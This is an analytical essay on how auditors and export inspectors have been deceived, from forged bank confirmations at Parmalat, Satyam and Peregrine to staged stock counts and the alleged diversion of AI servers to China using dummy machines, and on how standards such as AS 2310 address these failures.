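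The account made up almost 40 percent of Parmalat's assets, according to an investors' lawsuit summarized by the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. CFO's *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?* reports that the evidence for it was a document dated 6 March 2003. When the story broke, nobody outside the company knew who had made the document. Bank of America had no Bonlat account, so if the auditor, Grant Thornton, had reached the right department there, the bank could only have denied that the account existed.

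The imaginary cash also helped Parmalat hide real debts. The SEC alleged that the company claimed to have used "excess cash balances" to buy back €2.9 billion of its own bonds, when it still owed the money. Parmalat's accounts therefore failed on completeness as well as existence, and the false cash made the absence of the debt look plausible. Lewis Kaplan, a federal judge in New York, later said that Parmalat had overstated its assets by more than $16 billion and understated its debt by nearly $10 billion, according to Courthouse News' *Parmalat Suits Against BofA, Auditor Dismissed*.

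The SEC's *First Amended Complaint* dates the fraud from at least 1997. It began to fail when Parmalat ran short of real cash. The CFO's *Parmalat* recounts that early in 2003 the company failed to sell up to €500 million of bonds to investors who doubted it could repay its existing debt. A $100 million note offering failed later that year after Parmalat's auditors asked about some of its accounts, and in December the company missed a bond payment.

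New managers then hired PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) for an emergency investigation of Bonlat and a Cayman investment fund, according to Just Food. On 17 December, Bank of America's New York branch told Grant Thornton that it had no account in Bonlat's name. Parmalat disclosed the shortfall two days later.

Parmalat could not make a bond payment, which a company with nearly €4 billion in cash and securities should be able to do. The bondholders had in effect tested whether those assets existed, in a way the auditors had not.

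### Satyam: the client carried the post

Satyam Computer Services, based in Hyderabad, employed more than 50,000 people and had shares traded in New York. Its false balances were spread across several banks. The SEC's *Complaint* (2011) alleges that senior managers had staff enter 6,603 false invoices, worth about $1.1 billion in revenue, between 2003 and September 2008. Staff used a special login that counted the invoices as revenue but hid them from business unit heads, who would have known their teams had never done the work. The managers then forged bank statements to make it look as if customers had paid.

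By September 2008, Satyam was reporting $379.6 million in an account at the Bank of Baroda that actually held $10.8 million. It also reported $784.6 million in fixed deposits and interest at five other banks, where it had $2.1 million.

The auditors were two of PwC's Indian affiliates, Price Waterhouse Bangalore and Lovelock & Lewes. PCAOB (2011) found that they had relied on Satyam's managers both to send the confirmation requests to the banks and to bring back the supposed replies. This violated their own audit plan and the PCAOB's standards. It also meant that checking with several banks gave no extra protection, because the managers only had to hand over six forged replies. If the auditors had written to the banks themselves, the managers would have needed a way to corrupt or intercept the reply from every bank with a false balance.

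SEC (2011) found that audit teams across PwC's Indian network, not just the one at Satyam, "routinely relinquished control" of cash confirmations to their clients and rarely followed up with the banks. According to the SEC's order, the network reviewed its audit quality every year but did not recognize the problem until after the fraud became public. Five affiliates agreed to pay $7.5 million in penalties to the SEC and the PCAOB, without admitting or denying the PCAOB's findings.

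The affiliates pointed out that neither order had found intentional wrongdoing (Governance Now, *No intentional wrongdoing in Satyam case, says PW India*, 2011). This is a fair point, but it means Satyam's managers could have deceived the auditors for years without bribing any of them.

India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), made the more serious accusation that the auditors had received some confirmations directly from banks, showing the true balances, and ignored them. According to the charges in SEBI's *Order* of January 2018, they used the confirmations that came through Satyam instead, despite huge differences between the two. SEBI also charged that the auditors could not produce any request sent directly to the Bank of Baroda's New York branch, which supposedly held about three-quarters of Satyam's current-account money, and that they had not checked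 the balances through internet banking, though they did this for other clients.

The affiliates contested the charges, and SEBI lists four tribunal appeals connected with the order. If the charge about the direct replies is right, the auditors already had the evidence they needed, and better control over the mailing of confirmations would not have helped unless someone had compared the two sets of figures.

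On 16 December 2008, Satyam announced that it would buy control of two property and infrastructure companies from the family of its chairman, B. Ramalinga Raju. In the confession that ended the fraud, Raju later called the deal a last attempt to replace fictitious assets with real ones. Satyam's books would have shown cash it did not have being exchanged for real companies. Investors objected to sending most of Satyam's liquid assets to the Raju family, Satyam's New York-traded shares fell by more than half, and the company dropped the deal the same day.

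Raju confessed by letter on 7 January 2009. According to the text published by SEBI, 50.40 billion of the 53.61 billion rupees of cash on Satyam's books at the end of September 2008 did not exist. That was about $1 billion, or 94 percent of the total.

### Peregrine: the post office box

Peregrine Financial Group was a futures broker based in Cedar Falls, Iowa. Its customers deposited money to cover possible losses on their trades, and American law required the broker to keep those deposits in a separate bank account. Peregrine's owner and chief executive, Russell Wasendorf, stole more than $215 million of this money.

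The details come mostly from *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013) by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures brokers in the United States. The CFTC filed the complaint against Peregrine's bank, U.S. Bank, so its account of the bank's conduct is one side of a lawsuit. Wasendorf, however, pleaded guilty and received a 50-year prison sentence.

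Peregrine eventually claimed to have more than $200 million of customer money at U.S. Bank, but the average balance from May 2005 was about $15.7 million. Wasendorf made false bank statements with Photoshop and an inkjet printer. He also rented a post office box in Cedar Falls and printed its address on the statements as the bank's. When his auditor or the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, mailed a confirmation form to that address, he typed in the balance he needed, forged a bank officer's signature and mailed the form back.

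Peregrine's auditor, Veraja-Snelling, mailed the bank request herself, an apparently more careful step than Satyam's auditors took, but she had no control over the exchange because she let the client choose the address. The CFTC found in its order against her that Peregrine's accounting staff had prepared the request and the envelope, so she mailed it to Wasendorf's box.

Wasendorf also asked U.S. Bank to discuss the account only with him, and an internal bank record for the account included the instruction "no account balance confirmations authorized". The CFTC alleged that the bank knew these demands were highly unusual. Peregrine's banker, who had access to the true balance, had also reviewed a 2004 financial statement that put the account at $90.1 million, when its balance never exceeded $54 million. But Wasendorf had been a valued customer for more than 30 years, and the CFTC alleged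 that the bank considered it important to keep his goodwill.

In May 2011 the same banker received a confirmation form from the NFA and returned it with the true balance, $7.1 million. She then told Wasendorf about the form and gave him a copy. He sent the NFA a falsified version showing a balance of $218,650,550.

The CFTC does not explain in the complaint how the NFA handled the two replies. Perhaps somebody took the second one for a correction. As with the corrected letter from Wirecard's trustee, the right response was to contact the bank again through a number or address found independently, because correcting a form does not add $211 million to a real balance. Peregrine kept operating for another 14 months.

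During an NFA audit in July 2012, Peregrine claimed to hold more than $220 million of customer funds but held about $5.1 million, according to Legal Newsline's *CFTC alleges fraud on part of Peregrine Financial*. On 9 July, Wasendorf attempted suicide and left a confession. He wrote that the forgeries had begun nearly 20 years earlier, as InvestmentNews' *Peregrine chief Wasendorf lied to regulators, U.S. charges* reports.

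The usual explanation for the timing is that the NFA was moving from mailed forms to an electronic confirmation service, so its next request would not go through the post office box. This is plausible, although the CFTC did not mention the change in its 2013 complaint and wrote only that the authorities were about to uncover the fraud. Wasendorf confessed that he had already learned to forge online bank statements, so an electronic service could stop him only if it connected the NFA to the bank without using any address or document he supplied.

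### The four cases compared

| Case | Declared | Actually there | Who controlled the exchange with the bank | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parmalat | €3.95 billion in one account | Nothing | A forger supplied the bank's reply | At least 1997 to 2003 for the whole fraud; about nine months for the 2003 letter | A cash shortage, then the bank's denial |
| Satyam | About $1.1 billion in cash | About $66 million | Managers sent the requests and returned the replies | 2003 to January 2009 | A failed purchase, then the chairman's confession |
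| Peregrine | Over $220 million | About $5.1 million | The owner, through a post office box | Nearly 20 years | A regulator's audit and, by the usual account, electronic confirmation; then the owner's confession |
| Wirecard | €1.9 billion in trust accounts | No trace found | A trustee, and later false bank documents | Disputed balances from 2016 to June 2020 | Press reports, a special audit, then the banks' denials |

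Peregrine's fraud used the cheapest tools and lasted longest. One likely reason it lasted is that its bank account was real. More than $325 million passed through the account between May 2005 and June 2012, so Wasendorf could usually pay customers who wanted their money, and bank staff who dealt with Peregrine saw a busy account. Parmalat had only a letter, so the company was in trouble as soon as it needed to spend the money.

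### What AS 2310 requires

For three decades, American auditors followed a confirmation standard written in 1991, when requests and replies were sent on paper. Its replacement, which kept the number *AS 2310*, applies to audits of fiscal years that end on or after 15 June 2025. PCAOB (2023) cited Wirecard and other recent frauds as a reason to pay more attention to how auditors confirm cash.

The new standard requires the auditor to keep control of the confirmation, and to establish that each request has the right address and goes to someone who knows about the balance. If a bank sends its reply to the company rather than the auditor, the auditor has to ask for it again. The standard lists three signs of possible interference: a reply from the wrong address, a reply without the original request or email chain, and a reply that does not identify its sender. The first two resemble signs in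 the international guidance on fraud.

The previous standard already required auditors to communicate directly with the third party, but PCAOB inspectors still found company staff sending confirmation requests or receiving replies. The PCAOB does not expect the new standard to end such failures.

Newer rules cover electronic intermediaries, which are services that carry requests and replies between auditors and banks. Many American banks will not answer an auditor any other way. Before using an intermediary, the auditor must understand the controls that prevent people from intercepting or altering messages, and determine that they work. The auditor must also check whether the client could override those controls, for instance because it owns part of the service. The auditor may not use the intermediary if the client could override the controls, or if the controls are inadequate and other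 tests cannot make up for it.

The largest change is that auditors must now confirm cash held by third parties or check it by directly accessing records kept by a knowledgeable outside source. The old standard presumed that auditors would confirm what customers owed the company but had no equivalent rule for bank balances, though many large audit firms had their own policies on them. Auditors can still choose which accounts to test, based on how the company manages its money. An auditor who uses neither method when cash is a significant risk must tell the company's audit committee.

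In a related edit, the PCAOB removed cash from a list of items that might carry a low risk of misstatement. Auditors use that list to help decide how far to rely on the company's internal auditors. The change was overdue, given what happened at Satyam.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), whose standards cover audits of unlisted companies, has also revised its confirmation rules. The new rules likewise address direct access to an outside source's records and take effect on 15 December 2028, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA’s Auditing Board Updates Confirmation Standards*.

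### Which of these frauds it would have stopped

The new standard applied to none of these audits, and it would not have bound everyone involved had it existed then. The NFA was a regulator, not an auditor, and Wirecard's shares were not registered with the SEC. But we can still ask what would have happened if everyone had followed the same rules.

Satyam is the clearest case. The new standard would have required the auditors to write to the banks themselves, as the old rules already did, and honest replies would have revealed the missing billion. The new standard makes this duty harder to misread, which would matter if the Indian affiliates had misunderstood it, but much less if their staff had let clients handle the confirmations because it was convenient.

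Parmalat would probably have failed the test too. If the auditor's request had reached Bank of America at an address the auditor had checked, the bank would have denied the account's existence months before it did so in December 2003. The new rule would also have let the auditor look for the account directly in the bank's records, which contained no such account.

For Peregrine, the result depends on how carefully the auditor checks the address. Wasendorf's replies came from the address on the request, appeared to carry a bank officer's signature, and were written on the auditor's own form, so they would have triggered none of the three warning signs. An auditor following the duty to address the request properly would have caught him only by looking up the bank's address somewhere other than in Peregrine's papers. The standard does not specify how to do this, and an auditor in a hurry could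 compare the envelope with a bank statement and find that the addresses matched.

An electronic service that had independently verified the bank's identity would have been safer. So would logging in to the bank's secure website, which the PCAOB gives as an example of what to do when confirmation fails. But the auditor would have needed to see the site directly, because a printout from Wasendorf would have been no more reliable than his paper statements.

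Wirecard is the hardest case to judge because a trustee stood between the company and the bank. The standard does not explicitly require auditors to confirm money held through a trustee with the bank, though a rule written with Wirecard in mind could easily have done so. An auditor could therefore argue that the trustee was the third party that held the cash, and that its letters satisfied the rule. I think this argument is weak because the standard requires a source that knows about the balance, and a trustee's knowledge of a bank balance comes from the bank. The standard also directs auditors to consider the substance of the company's arrangements with third parties when they choose which cash to test.

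### Ways round the standard

Some frauds could survive an auditor who obeyed every word of AS 2310.

The simplest way to get a false bank confirmation is to recruit somebody at the bank, as apparently happened in the Philippines for Wirecard. The auditing standard says auditors should consider what they know about a respondent's motives and bias, and suggests addressing the request to a particular person in the organization when there is a fraud risk. An electronic service can make recruitment harder by sending requests to a central department instead of a local branch, where staff may know the client well. A cheat would then need an accomplice in that department.

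An honest bank employee can also undermine a confirmation. Peregrine's banker gave the NFA the right balance, but she also showed Wasendorf the form, which warned him and gave him a template for a forged reply. AS 2310 has no rule for bank employees, who are outside the PCAOB's authority. Auditors can partly protect themselves by treating any second reply as suspect until they have called the bank.

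A company can also mislead an auditor with cash that is real but pledged to someone else. The CFTC alleged that Peregrine did this in August 2011, when it guaranteed a $6.4 million loan from U.S. Bank to a construction company owned by Wasendorf and his son. Peregrine gave the bank a claim over all its property held at the bank, including the customers' account, which held about $7.6 million at the time. An accurate confirmation of that balance would not have shown that the bank could take most of the money if the construction company failed to pay.

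Asking the bank about guarantees would have revealed this, if the bank had answered fully. The new standard requires auditors only to *consider* asking about loans, guarantees and other ties, depending on the risk. In the PCAOB's language, this means they must think about asking but don't have to ask. That seems too weak to me. The auditor is already writing to the bank, so a few more questions would add little work, and a pledge can make a confirmed balance almost worthless to other creditors.

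Cash borrowed briefly to inflate a balance is even harder to detect. Suppose a company claims $500 million but has only $100 million. It borrows $400 million from a friendly lender on 31 December and repays it on 2 January. The bank truthfully confirms a year-end balance of $500 million. If the company leaves the loan off its accounts, the cash passes the existence test but the company's debts are understated. Asking the bank about the balance would not reveal the missing loan unless the same bank had made it.

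To find the loan, an auditor can ask the bank for all large movements in the weeks before and after the year's end. The auditor can also check whether the interest earned fits the declared balance. At 4 percent, $500 million held all year would earn $20 million, while $100 million would earn only $4 million. The interest figure must also come from the bank, since Satyam's managers invented the interest along with the deposits.

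Finally, managers can ask the auditor not to confirm an item. The PCAOB considered requiring auditors who receive such a request to find out why, use other tests and inform the audit committee, but it left this out of the final standard. The general rule on cash still applies, so a request from managers does not exempt a bank balance from checking. But confirmation is often optional for other assets and debts, and an auditor who agrees not to seek it may never learn what the third party would have said.

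## Physical stock counts that were deceived, from McKesson and Robbins to AI servers

An auditor can physically count stock in a warehouse, unlike money in a bank. Faking stock for an inspection takes far more work than forging a bank letter, but some fraudsters have done it. In the most recent case, US prosecutors say a group filled a warehouse in Southeast Asia with thousands of imitation AI servers after sending the real ones to China.

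### McKesson & Robbins: nobody went to look

Before 1939, American auditors did not have to physically inspect a company's inventory. Many checked the purchase invoices and the arithmetic, and accepted the managers' signed statement of the quantities.

McKesson & Robbins was a large drug company with shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Its president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, a convicted swindler. Three of his brothers helped him under false names. Two worked at the company, and the third ran a sham sales agency, W. W. Smith & Company. On paper, the crude-drug department bought goods from Canadian suppliers, left them in the suppliers' warehouses and sold them through the agency, but the goods and the customers were imaginary. The SEC later found that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets on the company's 1937 balance sheet was fictitious, including roughly $10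 million of inventory and $9 million supposedly owed by customers.

The auditor, Price Waterhouse, checked the paperwork and found it consistent, because one family had written all of it. The auditor's staff did not visit the Canadian warehouses, where one trip would have exposed the missing stock, and they did not write to the customers who supposedly owed the $9 million. They did get letters confirming the stock, but these came from the suppliers, which were part of the sham. Wirecard's auditors later made much the same mistake with a trustee.

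The company's treasurer, Julian Thompson, began to wonder why the department's profits went into more stock and never came back as cash. He looked into W. W. Smith and found that the credit reports on it were forged. McKesson & Robbins went into receivership in December 1938, and Musica shot himself later that month.

In 1939 the American accountants' professional body told its members to attend stock counts and write directly to a client's debtors where practicable and reasonable. Until then both steps had been optional. The SEC concluded in a 1940 report that Price Waterhouse had followed the customary procedures but had not been vigilant enough. The firm returned more than $500,000 in fees.

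The new duty would probably have stopped Musica, because he could not plausibly have filled several warehouses with $10 million of drugs for an auditor's visit. But it also gave later fraudsters a reason to stage stock for auditors to see.

### The salad oil tanks

Anthony De Angelis ran Allied Crude Vegetable Oil, which stored soybean oil in a tank farm in Bayonne, New Jersey. A subsidiary of American Express supervised the tanks and issued receipts stating how much oil they held, and De Angelis used the receipts as security for loans. His lenders therefore had a third party on site who could inspect the tanks on any day, which most auditors cannot do.

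The inspectors usually opened a hatch at the top of a tank, lowered a measuring tape and took a sample. Oil floats on water, so if a tank holds 30 feet of water under 2 feet of oil, the tape shows 32 feet of liquid and a sample from the top is pure oil. De Angelis's men filled tanks this way. Some tanks reportedly had a narrow compartment full of oil directly under the hatch, so that even a deeper sample would contain only oil. Pipes connected the tanks, and workers could pump the same oil from one to the next ahead of the inspectors. Many of the people taking the measurements had worked for De Angelis before they joined the American Express payroll.

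By most accounts, an anonymous caller told American Express about one of the trick compartments in 1960. The company inspected and found water in several tanks, but accepted the explanation that a steam pipe had leaked.

The scheme lasted until November 1963, when De Angelis lost heavily on bets that the price of oil would rise, and his company went bankrupt. Lenders then tried to collect their oil and found mostly water. They lost around $150 million in 1963 dollars.

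Inspectors could have exposed the water cheaply by taking a sample from the bottom of each tank. They could have countered the pumping by measuring all the tanks at once or sealing the valves beforehand. They could also have compared the receipts with government statistics. By the usual account, the receipts eventually covered more soybean oil than those statistics showed in the entire country. This comparison would not have required a visit to Bayonne, and De Angelis could not have tampered with it.

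### Phar-Mor's four stores

Phar-Mor was an American discount drugstore chain with about 300 branches when it collapsed in 1992. It sold many goods too cheaply to make a profit. Staff at headquarters kept the losses in what they called bucket accounts and, before the annual audit, disguised them as extra stock spread across the branches. The stores therefore held much less stock than the books showed. The fraud totaled roughly $500 million.

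The auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, attended stock counts at only about four stores a year, and they told Phar-Mor well in advance which ones they would visit. Headquarters left the false entries out of those stores' books and made sure their shelves were full. Several of the people who ran the fraud had worked for Coopers & Lybrand, so they knew how the auditors would use the count results.

The advance notice did more damage than the small sample of four stores. If only a third of the 300 stores had false entries, four stores picked at random would include at least one of these about 80 percent of the time. Phar-Mor knew which four to keep free of false entries, so the chance was zero, and it would still have been zero with forty stores announced in advance.

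The discovery began when a travel agent mentioned to an investor in Phar-Mor that the chain had sent a check for a minor basketball league's expenses. Phar-Mor's president, Mickey Monus, had been using company money to support the league.

### The AI server scheme, as prosecutors describe it

Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the world's AI computing. Exporters need an American license to send the more powerful GPUs to China. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to evade this rule by *diversion*, moving controlled goods to a forbidden user or use. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

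The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a press release, stresses that everything in the indictment is an allegation. It describes the scheme as follows:

1. Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order servers that were supposedly for its own use.
2. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1.
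3. A logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.
4. The defendants and Company-1's executives gave Super Micro false documents showing Company-1 as the end user.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The release says that at least $510 million worth went to China in about three weeks, between late April and mid-May 2025, though news reports often describe the whole $2.5 billion as diverted.

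The number of machines is unclear. An FBI official quoted in the release spoke of "hundreds of servers", but the same official's statement in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, mentions only "significant quantities". Hundreds seems low for $510 million, unless the servers were very large systems.

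Super Micro's financial accounts might not have shown anything odd, because Company-1 paid for its servers. The Wire China puts its purchases at 5% of Super Micro's revenue in 2024 and 2025. The lie was about what happened to the servers after the sale, which was a matter for the company's export compliance staff.

Those staff did become suspicious. The indictment says they put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw and Chang then allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor, managing the auditors' access with Company-1's executives, and helping produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying.

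A commentator in Fortune (2026) calls the scheme sophisticated and says the compliance function apparently failed to detect it. This seems slightly unfair to the people who stopped the shipments. They had asked a good question about data center space, but they were investigating sales that a board member wanted, and the answers came from people he was allegedly working with.

### The August audit and the December inspection

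In August 2025, Super Micro's auditors came to check that Company-1 still had the servers it had bought. Prosecutors say that the real servers had already gone to China, and that the defendants had staged thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 claimed to store its servers.

One of the compliance auditors allegedly did not see the dummies in person. Sun took photos and videos of them for him while he was, in the indictment's words, "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1, as KION reports. Images from an intermediary thus replaced the auditor's own inspection. Anyone who later read that the audit had covered the warehouse would have had no way to tell that he had seen only images.

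The US Department of Commerce arranged its own visit for December 2025. To prepare for it, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers, stuck these on the dummies and their boxes, and repacked the dummies in Super Micro's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded them at work. The Indian Express reports that the indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

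It is unclear whether the December display fooled anyone. The Department of Justice calls it an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say what the officer concluded. Prosecutors filed charges three months later, so the investigation may already have been under way. The August audit is stronger evidence that physical inspection failed, because Company-1 evidently got through it without Super Micro exposing the scheme.

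### What one defendant has admitted

On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods from the United States and to obstruct justice. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027 and that the terms of any cooperation are secret.

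Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges and had still not appeared in court by October, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

Sun's plea makes it hard to argue that there was no conspiracy to divert servers, but it does not establish what Liaw knew or ordered. No trial has tested the $2.5 billion figure or the number of dummy servers. If Sun is cooperating, he also has a reason to shape his account of the other two men to suit prosecutors.

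Super Micro itself is not a defendant. Its chief executive has argued that the men deceived the company, which said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Its independent directors have opened an investigation. In November, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said it was investigating Super Micro too and complained of limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. The company says it has been responsive.

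### Arriving without notice

The alleged preparations for the December inspection depended on advance notice, because two men had to relabel and repack the dummies left over from August. An officer who arrived a few days earlier might have found a heap of unlabeled dummies or seen the hair dryer in use.

But a government would find it harder than an auditor to carry out a surprise inspection. Coopers & Lybrand could have kept its list of stores to itself. An American official has no power to search a warehouse abroad, and needs the consent of the owner and usually of the host government. Either could tip off the people under inspection, even unintentionally.

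One partial solution is to get consent for a long list of sites well in advance and announce the choice on the morning of the visit. The inspected party would then have to keep every site ready all the time. It could still do this with dummies, but it would need enough for every site, would have to pay for the space, and would need more people to keep the secret. Inspectors could also visit twice, because a cheat who has borrowed real servers for one day may have trouble borrowing them again the following week.

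Advance notice matters much less if the inspector can tell a real server from a replica. A customer who takes a week to let the inspector in is suspicious, but if the servers are genuine and have the right serial numbers, the delay has probably done little harm.

### Switching a server on

A non-working replica can't run a program, so if Company-1 had only dummies in the warehouse, the auditors could have exposed the deception by plugging in one machine they chose themselves. If the defendants had mixed real servers with replicas, the auditors would have needed a larger random sample, but still only a few dozen machines unless the replicas were rare.

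Testing servers in a storage warehouse can be difficult because a server with eight of these GPUs can draw 10 kilowatts or more at full load, and the warehouse may not have suitable power or cooling. Owners may also worry that an inspector will damage a machine that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the inspector can check that a server works without running it at full load, and could have a few machines moved to a proper data center. The inspector would have to stay with the machines during the move to make sure nobody swaps them.

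Even opening the cases and looking for the GPUs would have been better than reading the labels on the outside. Prosecutors have not said how accurate the replicas were, so the insides may have been convincing too. But it seems unlikely that anyone would pay to make the insides of thousands of replicas convincing if the inspectors were only going to look at boxes.

Storing the servers in a warehouse should have raised questions, because AI servers lose value quickly as newer chips come out and a genuine buyer has a strong reason to put them to work. If the servers cost $350,000 each, which is a guess, $2.5 billion would buy about 7,000 of them. At 10 kilowatts each, they would need about 70 megawatts before cooling. A data center of that size has an electricity contract, and the utility's records would be much harder to fake than a lease. The compliance team could have asked Company-1 for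 permission to contact the utility directly.

### Serial numbers and labels

An inspector who reads 200 serial numbers off servers and finds them all on the manufacturer's list has checked only the stickers, which can be removed with warm air and put on other servers. The inspector will still naturally feel that the servers are the right ones, because serial numbers are specific.

An identifier inside the chip is much harder to move. Once a server is running, software can read the serial number stored in a GPU, but someone who controls the software could make it display any number. Nvidia's recent data center GPUs also each contain a unique secret cryptographic key. An inspector can send the chip a random number, have it sign the number with its key, and check the signature against a certificate from Nvidia. A cheat would need the genuine chip to produce a valid signature.

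A dummy with a network connection could still pass this test by sending the inspector's number to the real GPU in China and relaying its answer. The inspector would first have to disconnect the machine from any network and make sure it had no hidden radio link. Relaying is also a problem for checks based on how quickly a chip replies from a distance.

Printed serial numbers can still be useful when they appear in records that the cheat did not prepare for the inspector. In November 2026, Bloomberg found the serial numbers of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese documents and linked them to a 72-chip system in a Shanghai data center. The system's manufacturer, Gigabyte Technology of Taiwan, then traced the numbers to servers it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*.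 Gigabyte said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. It had required its customers to promise in writing not to divert servers.

These serial numbers were informative because Bloomberg started from equipment that was reportedly in China and worked back to the sale. Super Micro's auditors at Company-1 had worked in the other direction, starting from a list of sales and looking for the servers in a warehouse, where someone could make a replica match the list. Whoever recorded the serial numbers in China was presumably not trying to fool an American inspector.

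Reuters found that Chinese central bank records listed up to $270 million of AI computing equipment that companies had used to raise financing, much of it at the same Shanghai site. A borrower who offers servers as security has to tell the lender that they exist, so a company could have reason both to hide its chips from Washington and to document them carefully for its bank.

### The Taiwanese indictments

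On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, announced indictments over a separate smuggling scheme. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* reports that the accused include a senior Nvidia manager, also surnamed Chang, and two senior employees of Super Micro. They allegedly shipped 74 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to China through Japan and Indonesia. Taiwanese authorities seized another 56 before export.

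The Business Times reports that the manager and eight others were indicted, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives a total of eight. Prosecutors describe the manager as the core figure and are seeking a five-year prison sentence for forgery and breach of trust. They have not accused Nvidia or Super Micro of wrongdoing.

This case involves far fewer servers than the New York case, but the alleged role of an Nvidia manager is worrying because an inspector who doubted a customer's documents would normally ask Nvidia or the server maker to confirm them. If the inspector's contact there is part of the scheme, the reply is as unreliable as one from a bribed bank clerk, and the same precautions apply.

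After Taiwan detained the manager in July, Nvidia said it sold mainly to well-known partners, who helped it ensure that sales complied with export rules. Those partners depend on assurances from their customers. Gigabyte had written promises from its buyers, and Super Micro had Company-1's false documents. Nvidia's confidence in where its chips are may therefore depend on a statement from someone it has never met.

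By July, the investigations were reportedly pushing Nvidia to tighten its checks on AI servers further (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*). Nvidia is well placed to do this because it can verify its own chips' signatures and refuse to supply a server maker that won't cooperate. But it also earns money from every sale, including those that end up in China.

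### How many inspectors the United States has

The December visit was an *end-use check*, in which an official looks at whether the declared buyer has the exported goods and is using them for the declared purpose. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is responsible for these checks. Its export control officers, who live abroad, carry out many of them.

In June 2025, 12 such officers had to cover the whole world and every kind of controlled good, including machine tools and aircraft parts as well as AI chips. The head of the bureau told Congress that he wanted 30 (Axios, 2025).

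BIS reported roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year in the early 2020s. If the 12 officers did all of them, each would have to do around 80 to 125 a year, or about two a week, on top of travel and dealing with local governments. But embassy staff and agents visiting from the United States do some of the work. At this pace, a check can easily amount to a meeting, a walk through the building and a look at some labels.

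The bureau's investigators at home are busy too, each handling 26 cases and 19 leads on average, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The bureau asked for $303 million for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million in 2024, with most of the increase going to enforcement. That request is well below the value of the servers that Company-1 allegedly sent to China in three weeks.

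Congress seems to have given the bureau less than it wanted. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports a 23 percent budget increase for fiscal 2026, while the request was 59 percent above the 2024 level. For fiscal 2027, the bureau has asked for 40 more officers abroad and 290 more enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm.

The Next Web's commentary goes a little too far in arguing that the controls rely almost entirely on what buyers declare and on the honesty of every intermediary, since Taiwan stopped 56 servers and New York prosecutors have a guilty plea. But its basic complaint is fair, and more officers would fix only part of the problem. Although 30 officers could inspect far more warehouses than 12 officers could, a competent cheat could pass every inspection if the officers announced their visits and read serial numbers off boxes.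 The extra staff would be more useful if each officer had time to choose sites shortly before visiting, bring someone who can test a server, and return for a second check.

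## Enron and NMC Health: debts and entities missing from the accounts

Counting stock and switching on servers can show whether declared goods are real. An auditor who visited all of Enron's pipelines and power plants would have found little wrong, because most of them were real. Enron's accounts failed on completeness, because they left out debts that belonged on them, and on *valuation*, the claim that each item is recorded at a fair amount.

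The best-known account of the Enron case is the Powers Report (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002, *Report of Investigation*), written by a committee of Enron's directors led by Powers, a law school dean. It examined about two dozen deals between Enron and partnerships that its own finance staff ran. The committee could not force anyone to talk. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, answered almost no questions, and the auditor, Arthur Andersen, did not let the committee interview its staff. Herbert Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee during the deals, so he left the judgments about the board to his two colleagues.

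### The 3 percent rule

Enron expanded quickly in the late 1990s, often into projects that would take years to earn anything. Borrowing to fund them threatened its credit rating, which its energy trading depended on, and issuing new shares would have reduced its earnings per share. Enron therefore had separate entities do much of the borrowing.

A company must normally *consolidate* a business it controls, which means adding that business's assets and debts to its own. American accountants made an exception for some *special purpose entities*, which are legal entities that a company sets up for a narrow purpose. The company could leave such an entity off its balance sheet if an independent owner controlled it, had invested at least 3 percent of the entity's capital, and kept that investment at risk throughout.

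The other 97 percent of an entity's funding could be debt. SEC staff regarded 3 percent as a minimum that might be too low for a risky entity, but Enron's finance staff used it as a target. Lenders to Enron needed to know who would have to pay if an entity failed, and the 3 percent test did little to show that.

### Chewco's missing $6.6 million

In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, California's public employee pension fund, each put $250 million into an investment partnership called JEDI. They controlled it jointly, so Enron did not consolidate it. Four years later Enron wanted CalPERS to join a bigger partnership and agreed to buy out CalPERS's share of JEDI for $383 million. Unless Enron found a new independent partner, it would have to put JEDI's debts on its balance sheet.

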